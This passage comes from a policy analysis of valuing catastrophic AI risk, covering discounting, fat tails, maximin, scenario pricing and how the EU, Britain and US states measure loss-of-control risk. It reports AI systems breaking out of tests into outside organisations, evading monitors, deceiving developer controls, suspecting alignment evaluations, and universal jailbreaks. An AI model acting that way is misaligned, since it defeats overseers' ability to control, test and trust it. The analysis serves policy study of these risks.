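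Cost-benefit analysis can also value AI disasters less severe than extinction. An earlier RAND report, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2025), covers events ranging from industrial accidents to extinction. RAND describes it as a study of what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) explains that Jackson and Frelinger based their AI scenarios on cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Officials who think a figure for extinction is meaningless could use one of these scenarios instead. Their analysis would omit the worst outcomes, but it would include an estimated cost for a serious, unprecedented accident.

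### Precedents from terrorism and nuclear power

Governments already estimate the cost of disasters with few or no precedents. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

The US government has a financial interest in estimating the risk of terrorism, because Congress agreed after the attacks of September 2001 to share insurers' losses from it. Once an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses, the government pays 80% of losses above each insurer's deductible. The whole programme is capped at $100 billion a year.

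Pricing an attack in this way estimates its cost but not its probability, which is enough for a break-even calculation. Suppose a security rule costs $500 million a year and the attack it targets would cost $10 billion. The rule breaks even if it prevents one such attack every 20 years, and security officials can debate whether that is realistic. Insurers' figures are less useful for the worst AI disasters, because much of the harm would be uninsured and human extinction would leave no one to file claims.

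Nuclear regulators also estimate the probability. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculate the yearly chance of a severe reactor accident and the radiation dose people nearby would receive. In 1995 the commission set a price of $2,000 for each person-rem, meaning one person's exposure to one rem of radiation. It multiplied $3 million, the value it used for a life, by the risk of serious harm to health from one rem, about 7 in 10,000, and rounded the result from $2,100 to $2,000.

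Take an invented accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem. The expected harm to health is

0.00001 × 5,000,000 × $2,000 = $100,000 a year.

A safety device that halved the chance of an accident would be worth $50,000 a year, plus whatever it saved in contaminated land and lost electricity. The device might well cost more than that, so using the method consistently will not always favour more prevention, even when the accident would be dreadful.

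Too few reactors have melted down for analysts to get the 1 in 100,000 figure from past accidents alone, so they break the accident into a chain of smaller failures, such as a pump not starting and a backup generator failing. They then combine the rates of these failures, which come from operators' records. The method goes wrong if one cause disables several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011.

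An analyst could draw a similar chain for loss of control: a system tries to avoid oversight, a monitor misses the attempt, and a shutdown comes too late. But nobody has decades of records on how often AI monitors fail in ordinary use. A system that can deceive one safeguard may also be able to deceive the next, so multiplying the failure rates as if they were independent would understate the danger. The nuclear precedent is good evidence that a regulator can estimate the cost of a catastrophe before it happens, but that estimate depends on engineering data that AI regulators mostly lack.

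### Later deaths and deaths abroad

For effects on life and health, Treasury guidance sets a discount rate of 1.5% a year instead of the usual 3.5%. This is how the two rates change the cut that option 3 would need in order to break even, for an event that kills everyone in Britain:

| When the event would happen | At 3.5% | At 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| In 10 years | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
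| In 25 years | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 12,000 |
| In 50 years | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 8,500 |

Someone who expects a loss of control over AI within ten years can accept the Treasury's normal discount rate without changing the result much. Jones uses a rate of about 1% a year, and the large figures in that model depend partly on this low rate. But because the danger is only ten years away, they depend more on the assumed risk and on how well spending works.

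The period an assessment covers can matter more than the discount rate. The British assessment covered only ten years. If a rule imposed costs during that time and prevented a disaster in year 25, officials would count those costs but not the benefit. They could correct this by extending the period, but they would then also have to count any costs that continued after year ten.

Counting people abroad would change the answer far more, because Britain has less than 1% of the world's population. If officials valued 8 billion lives at £2 million each, option 3 would need to cut the risk by only about 1 in 2.1 million to break even, less than a hundredth of the cut needed if they counted only people in Britain. Officials could instead base the values on what people in each country are willing to pay to avoid risks, which would give lower values in poorer countries, where people can afford less.

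Governments have reasons to put their own residents first, and the two versions of Circular A-4 gave American agencies different instructions on whether to do so. Shulman and Thornley count only the risk to US citizens and still conclude that the United States should spend much more. That conclusion is harder to reach for a smaller country such as Britain, which would pay the whole cost of its rule while more than 99% of the people protected lived elsewhere. A strictly national calculation will therefore reject some measures that would be well worth their cost if benefits to the whole world were counted.

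Countries can reduce this problem by acting together. If Britain and nine other countries each paid £7.5 billion for rules that jointly cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, each would get the full benefit of the cut for a tenth of its total cost. If each had a population the size of Britain's, each would gain £13.4 billion. But a country would do even better by staying out if the other nine went ahead and achieved almost the same cut.

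### The benefits of AI that a rule might delay

A complete calculation would also include what people lose when a rule slows AI. The British total left out most lost innovation because officials had no figure for it. Suppose option 3 delayed by one year a medical use of AI that would save 5,000 lives annually in Britain. At £2 million a life, the delay would cost £10 billion, more than the £7.5 billion shortfall. To break even, option 3 would then need to cut the probability of an event that kills everyone by about 1 in 7,700, up from 1 in 18,000.

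The same value of a life applies to deaths AI might cause and deaths it might prevent, so it can favour taking risks. In earlier work, which the 2025 paper summarises, Jones asked what one-off chance of killing everyone would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. Relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes, because dying of a disease that AI would have cured is no better for the person than dying in an AI disaster. The 2025 paper assumes that AI will be developed and estimates only how much to spend on making it safer, so its results do not show that a government should slow AI down.

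Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the loss in AI services instead of money. In the model, an AI company starts with 50% of its computing power on research that makes its systems more capable, 5% on research that makes them safer, and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms top human experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control.

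To do more safety research, the company has to take computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the company's schedule unchanged. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems and delays everything the finished AI would provide. Which option does less harm depends mainly on how much computing power customers would get once the company had finished.

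In one scenario, full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, about two months' worth, and most of the extra safety research is done early, that chance falls to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Gan says these results follow from assumed risks and don't estimate the real danger. Gan also sets the 11.5% in advance. The model can find how to get the most safety for a given loss of services, but deciding how much loss to accept still requires some judgement of what avoiding a catastrophe is worth.

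Spending on safety does not always reduce the benefits of AI. Jackson argues that companies and countries should aim for the largest net benefit after subtracting losses from accidents and misuse. Frequent accidents could offset much of what AI produces, even if none were catastrophic. A country that adopted AI later but handled the risks better could then overtake one that moved first. Jackson's argument concerns national totals, not who gains and who loses. If Jackson is right, an estimate of lost innovation is too high when it assumes that AI would otherwise have worked without accidents. Officials should then subtract the damage those accidents would have done before counting the rest as a cost of regulation.

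## When nobody can state the probability

In cost-benefit analysis, officials multiply the probability of a harm by its size. For loss of control over AI, experts disagree so much about the probability that the result could be almost any figure. Some writers think officials should estimate the probability anyway, while others think they should choose between policies using methods that don't require one.

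### Whether officials always have a probability

Deep uncertainty means that nobody has any basis for calculating a probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought this was true of the prospect of a European war and of the price of copper twenty years ahead, unlike roulette, where players know their odds exactly.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, considers what US agencies should do when they cannot estimate a risk's probability. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, lets them set out several plausible scenarios instead. Farber complains that the Circular gives no advice on how to write the scenarios or use them. He wants agencies to compare policies across the scenarios using a formal method and to explain why they chose that method. Otherwise, he fears, agencies seeking rigour will give catastrophes little attention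 in their analysis.

If Farber is right, regulators shouldn't leave a risk unassessed just because nobody can state its probability. The British officials who mentioned existential risk in 2023 could have described one future in which people lose control of AI and another in which they don't, and then asked how each policy option would fare in both.

Phillips-Robins thinks deep uncertainty makes no sense as an idea for policymakers. Someone may insist that nobody can estimate the chance of an attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but if that person still takes the train to work, they must think the chance very small. Regulators are in the same position, because doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a rule costing £50 million would halve the chance of a £1 trillion disaster this year. It breaks even at a probability of

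£50 million ÷ (£1 trillion × 0.5) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

A regulator who rejects a rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability of harm were too low to justify the cost, even if nobody has written that probability down.

Phillips-Robins also draws on a standard argument about betting. A gambler pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. The gambler spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather, because the two bets imply probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Keeping track of one's probabilities prevents this kind of loss. Refusing to bet also prevents it, but Phillips-Robins replies that a regulator can't refuse to decide.

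In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that this makes the probabilities reliable. He gives the example of his two Labradors, whose choices about cars and strangers would also let an observer infer probabilities.

An implied probability is also weak evidence of how likely the regulator thought the harm was, because it may have rejected the £50 million rule for another reason, such as that the rule probably wouldn't work or that the law didn't allow it. Phillips-Robins's argument is more convincing as a case for openness, since critics can dispute the 1 in 10,000 once officials have written it down. He doesn't trust such numbers on their own either, and wants agencies to justify the policy in words too.

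### How far the published estimates differ

The most recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, it asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts answered for two possible worlds, one where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

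An older and larger survey asked AI researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is closer to loss of control because it doesn't require anyone to die. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of the 1,321 researchers who responded to that question in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to an audience at Harvard. Figures from an earlier forecasting study appear in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

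| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40% to 60% |
| AI experts, earlier study | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
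| Superforecasters, earlier study | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. Among the AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The Harvard audience's figure is probably high largely because its members had chosen to attend an event about the danger. The 2026 survey closed before the July incidents in which AI systems broke out of their tests, so its figures may already be out of date.

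These differences are large enough to change decisions. Suppose a British rule would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction this century. Leaving discounting aside, and valuing 67 million lives at £2 million each, the superforecasters' figure makes the rule worth

0.0038 × 0.01 × 67 million × £2 million = £5.1 billion.

On the AI experts' estimate of 3%, the benefit is worth about £40 billion, so a rule costing £20 billion would pass. It would fail on the superforecasters' estimate. Officials would also have to choose between the median and the mean. The AI researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because some gave very high answers. An official who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean.

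Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' question. Their answers were much closer together, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88% of the answers. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing. An official who consulted several chatbots might therefore find a consensus that doesn't exist among experts.

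Forecasters agree more about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Officials could use such figures for an accident in a power grid, for example, while admitting that they had no estimate as solid for a permanent loss of control.

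### Fat tails

Even an official with a probability for every possible disaster could have trouble adding up the risks. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster only ten times less likely.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 30 |
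| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 50 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 60 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 70 |

Every row adds the same amount, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. At £2 million a life, the benefit of removing the whole risk is £80 million a year if the analyst stops at a million deaths, and £120 million if the analyst goes on to 100 million. A rule that removed the risk for £100 million a year would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

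This is a fat tail. If each tenfold rise in deaths made an event a hundred times less likely instead, the rows would add 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, and leaving out the largest events would hardly change the total. If it made an event five times less likely, each row would add twice as much as the last, and the billion-death event would account for half of the total.

Past records are a poor guide to fat-tailed risks. In the invented case, a century has about a 90% chance of passing without any event worse than the thousand-death one. An analyst with a typical century of data would estimate about 10 deaths a year, when the true average is 70.

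Phillips-Robins gives share prices as a real example of a fat tail. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the main American index was 50.3%. If the changes had followed a bell curve, the largest would have been about 16%. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat tails. Nobody knows whether losses from AI do, because there are too few to plot.

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate change. Scientists thought there was about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities followed a bell curve, there would be little chance of warming above about six degrees, but if the curve had a fat tail, there could be more than a 1% chance of warming above ten.

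Weitzman's "dismal theorem" says that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and people's dislike of risk, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, and society should give up nearly all its income to avoid it. The expected loss can be infinite even though people can't lose more than everything they have, because economists usually assume that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer.

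Suppose welfare equals −1 ÷ income, with normal income set at 1. Welfare is then −1 in normal times, −10 if income falls to a tenth and −100 if it falls to a hundredth. If the chances of these falls are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before, each possible fall lowers expected welfare by about 0.01. There is no limit to the number of falls to count, because income can always shrink by another factor of ten without reaching zero. An analyst who stopped at a thousandth of normal income would conclude that people should pay 2.8% of their income to remove the danger. An analyst who stopped at a millionth would conclude that they should pay 5.6%, and one who counted every possible fall would conclude that they should pay all of it.

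Phillips-Robins replies that extinction puts a limit on how bad things can get, and that people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But analysts have to choose the limit, and the answer depends heavily on which one they choose.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered economic models of climate change, objected that Weitzman's result holds only in the special case where the tail is very fat, people are strongly averse to risk, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. The invented case supports him on risk aversion. It assumes that halving someone's income makes an extra pound worth four times as much to them. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 uses a weaker aversion to risk, which makes the extra pound worth about 2.6 times as much. With that figure, each step would add less than the one before and the total would be finite.

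Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring for AI. Governments can cut emissions further if warming turns out worse than expected, but after a loss of control it would be too late to adjust, so they would have to learn from earlier warnings. Nordhaus himself took extreme outcomes seriously. In a passage Farber quotes, he recommends paying a kind of insurance premium against climate tipping points, including undiscovered ones.

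### Choosing without a probability

The main rules for deciding under deep uncertainty can give different answers to the same problem. The figures here are invented and show a country's net gain from three policies, compared with having no advanced AI.

| Policy | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | +£100 billion | −£1,000 billion |
| Compulsory safety testing | +£90 billion | −£300 billion |
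| Ban on advanced AI | £0 | £0 |

**Maximin.** Officials look only at the worst cases and choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. Here that is the ban.

**Weighing the best case against the worst.** Farber sees advantages in a softer version, in which officials choose a weight between 0 and 1 to express their pessimism:

score = weight × worst case + (1 − weight) × best case.

With a weight of 0.1, testing scores £51 billion, the ban zero and no new rule −£10 billion. Testing scores best at any weight between about 0.014 and 0.23. More pessimistic officials would choose the ban, and very optimistic ones would choose no new rule. The weight works like a probability of the worst case in this calculation, so Phillips-Robins could reasonably say that the method still uses probabilities. Farber defends the weight on the grounds that politicians and the public can understand a question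 about how pessimistic to be, and that elected officials should answer it openly rather than leave the answer inside an expert's model.

Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law extends this principle to AI and obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction. The principle's status outside environmental law is disputed, as some of the rulings cited in the paper acknowledge. The paper also discusses a stricter version, which would require developers to prove that a system is safe before selling it.

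Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who objects that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about the existential risk. They answer that precaution requires governments to find the cheapest way to reduce a danger, which is different from weighing all the costs and benefits. But governments can't find the cheapest way to reach a goal until someone has set the goal. The precautionary principle gives officials a reason to act but doesn't specify how much safety to require. In the invented table, it rules out ignoring the danger but doesn't settle the choice between testing and a ban.

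An engineer may give a bridge a safety margin by designing it to carry twice the load anyone expects. Similarly, a regulator could require an AI developer to stop well before the level of ability at which tests suggest that control might fail. Farber describes earlier work in which Sunstein proposed a margin against catastrophes, with the size of the margin depending on its cost. This avoids the extremes of maximin, but someone still has to decide what cost is too high.

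Officials can prefer the choice that is easier to reverse. Suppose that releasing a new kind of AI now would bring £10 billion if it is safe and cost £100 billion if it is not. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit to £9 billion, but tests would then show whether the system was safe. Waiting is better if the chance of danger is above about 1%, so officials can decide without knowing the exact probability if they can judge whether it is above or below that figure. If the tests would not help show whether the system was safe, waiting would lose £1 billion of the benefit without reducing the risk.

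The same principle can also favour delaying a rule. The 2003 Circular suggests that agencies short of data consider postponing a decision, but also notes that delay has costs, so these agencies face the evidence dilemma again.

Farber also describes a computer-based approach developed at RAND. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and test it again. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The approach requires a model of how each policy would perform, which is much easier to build for a reservoir than for an AI system trying to avoid oversight.

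### Sunstein on maximin

Sunstein takes maximin more seriously than many economists do. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that maximin is reasonable when three conditions hold: people cannot assign probabilities, they care little about what they could gain from the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, gives an example in which one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take the second.

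Sunstein argues that maximin can be rational under complete deep uncertainty, when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Economists often object that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, since a person who followed it would give up any gain to avoid a one-in-a-billion disaster. Sunstein replies that the objection depends on the person knowing those odds.

He doubts that regulators are often in that position. They can usually give a range, such as between 1% and 5%, and break-even analysis may be enough if the policy gets the same result, pass or fail, at every probability in that range. For loss of control, though, a range covering the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers would be too wide to give a clear result for many policies.

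Sunstein objects to maximin mainly because following it may mean giving up a great deal. He imagines a society that faces ten or more possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and many lesser dangers with known probabilities. If it spent everything on eliminating one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left to address a very serious harm with a 90% chance of happening.

A precaution can also rule out enormous benefits, which Sunstein calls "miracles". Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it to avoid a fairly small loss. For AI, he expects that eliminating every worst case would give up extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

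Finally, a precaution may create risks of its own. In the invented table, a ban has no downside, but a real one might lead developers to move to a country with weaker supervision. If that could end in the same £1,000 billion disaster, the ban would no longer have the least bad worst case, and testing would be the maximin choice. Phillips-Robins makes the broader point that most policies against a catastrophe make it less likely but not impossible, so every option may have the same worst case. Maximin then offers no basis for choosing between them.

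Sunstein therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without a probability. These answers count against a total ban on AI, because people would lose a great deal, but favour tests and emergency shutdown procedures if people would lose little by adopting them. Where the possible harm is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be unwise, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if they later prove excessive.

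### Putting prices on written scenarios

All these methods depend on someone having thought of the danger in the first place. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think this is the main difficulty with advanced AI. People tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, so a list of past accidents will leave out many future ones. They propose a procedure for extending the list:

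1. A team writes a detailed account of a disaster that has never happened, preferably including points at which someone could have prevented it.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the losses it would cause. They work separately from the writers.
3. The organisers combine these estimates with data from real events and publish the results.
4. The team writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

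Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to control exaggeration. A writer can produce a terrifying story about AI, but an underwriter who finds it far-fetched can give it a probability close to zero.

Carpenter and colleagues also use a mathematical model to estimate what an analyst misses by not doing this:

missed loss = share of scenarios overlooked × their total yearly frequency × average loss.

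Suppose there are three possible AI disasters, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $100 billion. An analyst who thinks of only one of them will miss

2/3 × 0.003 × $100 billion = $200 million a year.

This result depends on the underwriters' estimates being right on average. If they are much too high, the analyst who ignored the scenarios could be closer to the truth, a possibility Carpenter and colleagues discuss.

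They have not tried the whole procedure. They offer the model and illustrate it with the American exercise in which insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks and with their own outline of an attack planned with help from AI. Neither example involves an AI system escaping human control. Underwriters would also have to estimate probabilities from almost no claims for comparable events, a step the terrorism exercise mostly leaves out.

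A trial could begin with less extreme accidents, such as AI agents damaging a company's systems. Researchers could check within a few years whether underwriters' estimates were roughly right. The results would provide some, though limited, evidence of how well underwriters judge rare catastrophes.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that, in a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system with harmful goals might learn which scenarios people had prepared for and do something else. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make it harder for researchers to check one another's work. They also warn regulators against imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined a way the world could end.

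### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and allow an invented number to justify almost anything. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who put the cost of human extinction at a minimum of $600 trillion. At that price, a rule costing $50 million breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by

$50 million ÷ $600 trillion = about 1 in 12 million.

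Nobody can tell whether a rule reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 12 million or 1 in 12 billion, so an official who wanted the rule could claim the larger reduction. Opponents could likewise claim that the rule would raise that probability by 1 in 12 million, because it would delay AI that could stop a deadly pandemic. The two claims would cancel out, and neither side would have any evidence.

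Posner discussed how some scientists had suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If any such suggestion were enough to stop an activity, governments would have to prohibit a great deal of science. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's Mugging", because anyone could get money from someone who decides by expected value by threatening a large enough harm.

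Ignoring small probabilities altogether is unsatisfactory. Phillips-Robins compares a policy that is certain to save one life with one that has a 99.999% chance of saving a million. Almost everyone would choose the second. If the chance then falls slightly while the number of lives saved rises enormously, the new policy looks better still. After enough repetitions of this step the chance is minute, and anyone who rejects the final policy has to say which step was wrong.

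Phillips-Robins thinks the solution is to be more sceptical of larger claims. Suppose officials give a claim that a policy will save 10 lives a 1 in 2 chance of being true, a claim of 1,000 lives a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a claim of a billion lives a 1 in 10 billion chance. The expected numbers of lives saved are 5, 1 and 0.1, so the largest claim gets the least weight. But this works only if credibility falls faster than the size of the claim rises, which officials would have to judge case by case.

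The published estimates of the risk from AI are too high to dismiss it as a Pascal's Mugging on the grounds that it is tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260. Officials are more likely to invent numbers when they estimate how much a particular rule would reduce the risk, because the surveys measure only the overall risk. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to explain in words how a rule would work. For loss of control, they might identify the failure that a test would detect and the person with the power to stop the system.

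## Where governments do measure loss-of-control risk

Officials can test whether an AI system tries to escape human control before anyone agrees on how likely a disaster is. Several governments already run such tests or require AI companies to run them, and most of these governments also say they want to encourage innovation. This is the best evidence against the claim that the safety-versus-innovation framing keeps regulators from measuring loss-of-control risk. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the framing limits what regulators do after they measure it.

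### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them, as the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act in another way.

The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* begins with economic aims, including a better-functioning internal market and wider use of trustworthy AI. But the Code also makes developers assess loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A similar focus on the single market may be part of why officials overlooked this risk in the 2021 impact assessment, but it did not keep the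 risk out of the Code four years later.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each one, the developer does the following:

1. It identifies how the model could cause the harm.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
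3. It decides whether that level of risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The second step requires an estimate that British and European officials did not attempt in their impact assessments. But the developer both makes the estimate and writes the criteria for what is acceptable.

In an invented example, a developer decides not to release a model that evades its monitor in more than 1 in 1,000 trials. The first test finds six evasions in 1,000 trials. The developer adds a second monitor, repeats the test and finds none. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a model with a true rate of 3 in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing:

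(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05.

The developer would need about 3,000 trials without an evasion to be 95% confident that the evasion rate is below 1 in 1,000. That would be enough only if the model behaved the same way in use as in the test.

### The Commission's first cases

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It first used that power on loss of control after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had broken into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation,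 how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Stanciuc reports that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

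The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. Sources who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had questioned that interpretation in October because both incidents happened during testing. If the lawyers are right, a developer would have to assess loss of control before selling a model in Europe, but the Act's duties might not apply during the tests in which control failed.

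### Testing in Britain

The UK government says its AI Security Institute runs its own tests on leading AI systems before and after release, helps developers improve their safeguards, and funds research through a programme called the Alignment Project. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

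The AI Security Institute works under an openly pro-growth policy. In the same report, it describes AI as central to the government's plan for economic growth and gives public trust and safe adoption as reasons for dealing with security risks. Similar reasoning about trust led to prevented harm being left out of the totals in the 2023 impact assessment, but the institute uses it to help justify a large testing programme.

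Some of this testing measures how easily people can misuse a model, rather than the risk of a model escaping its operators' control. When the institute published its first trends report, the UK government highlighted the time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, although testers could still get around every system's safeguards.

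A more recent result relates more directly to loss of control. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the 3,000 clean trials in the invented example above would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave after release.

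The institute cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release, and the government said its first trends report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The Business Secretary has warned that tighter rules could make the country lose access to leading AI systems, so the safety-versus-innovation framing may help explain why Britain has not made its testing mandatory.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

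Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published between the veto and the signing, recommended an approach that "takes into account the importance of innovation" while reducing significant risks. The language of balance was therefore in use when the state developed a law that covers loss of control.

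SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the thresholds as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and quotes the law's reference to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Legislators could write this definition without estimating a probability or putting a consistent dollar value on a life. At the $10 million per life that US agencies often use, 50 deaths would be valued at $500 million, half the damage threshold.

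New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the New York act borrows California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, often word for word. Illinois enacted a law with a nearly identical definition in July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker described the law as part of setting "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", as quoted in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

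The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, compares the three laws and finds that each is built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ mainly in how they check what companies report. Bailey considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. His endorsement is notable because the think tank usually favours free markets.

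| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties 2028 |
| State body in charge of reports or enforcement | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
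| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Stronger than California's |

Illinois's audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on how those concerns are being handled. An engineer who noticed a model evading its monitors could report it through this channel even if managers preferred not to.

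California requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The consultancy KPMG lists three examples: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or injury; a catastrophic risk that materialises; and a model using deception to defeat its developer's controls.

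The deception category may let officials learn of a warning sign before anyone is hurt. But an agent that found an open route to the internet and broke into another company might not fit any of these three examples, because it would not necessarily have deceived its developer and the damage could fall far below $1 billion. States could therefore remain unaware of some of the near misses that would be most useful for estimating how often containment fails.

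The reports may also lack detail. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence to keep. Two companies could report similar escapes when only one had kept the records needed to work out why its system escaped.

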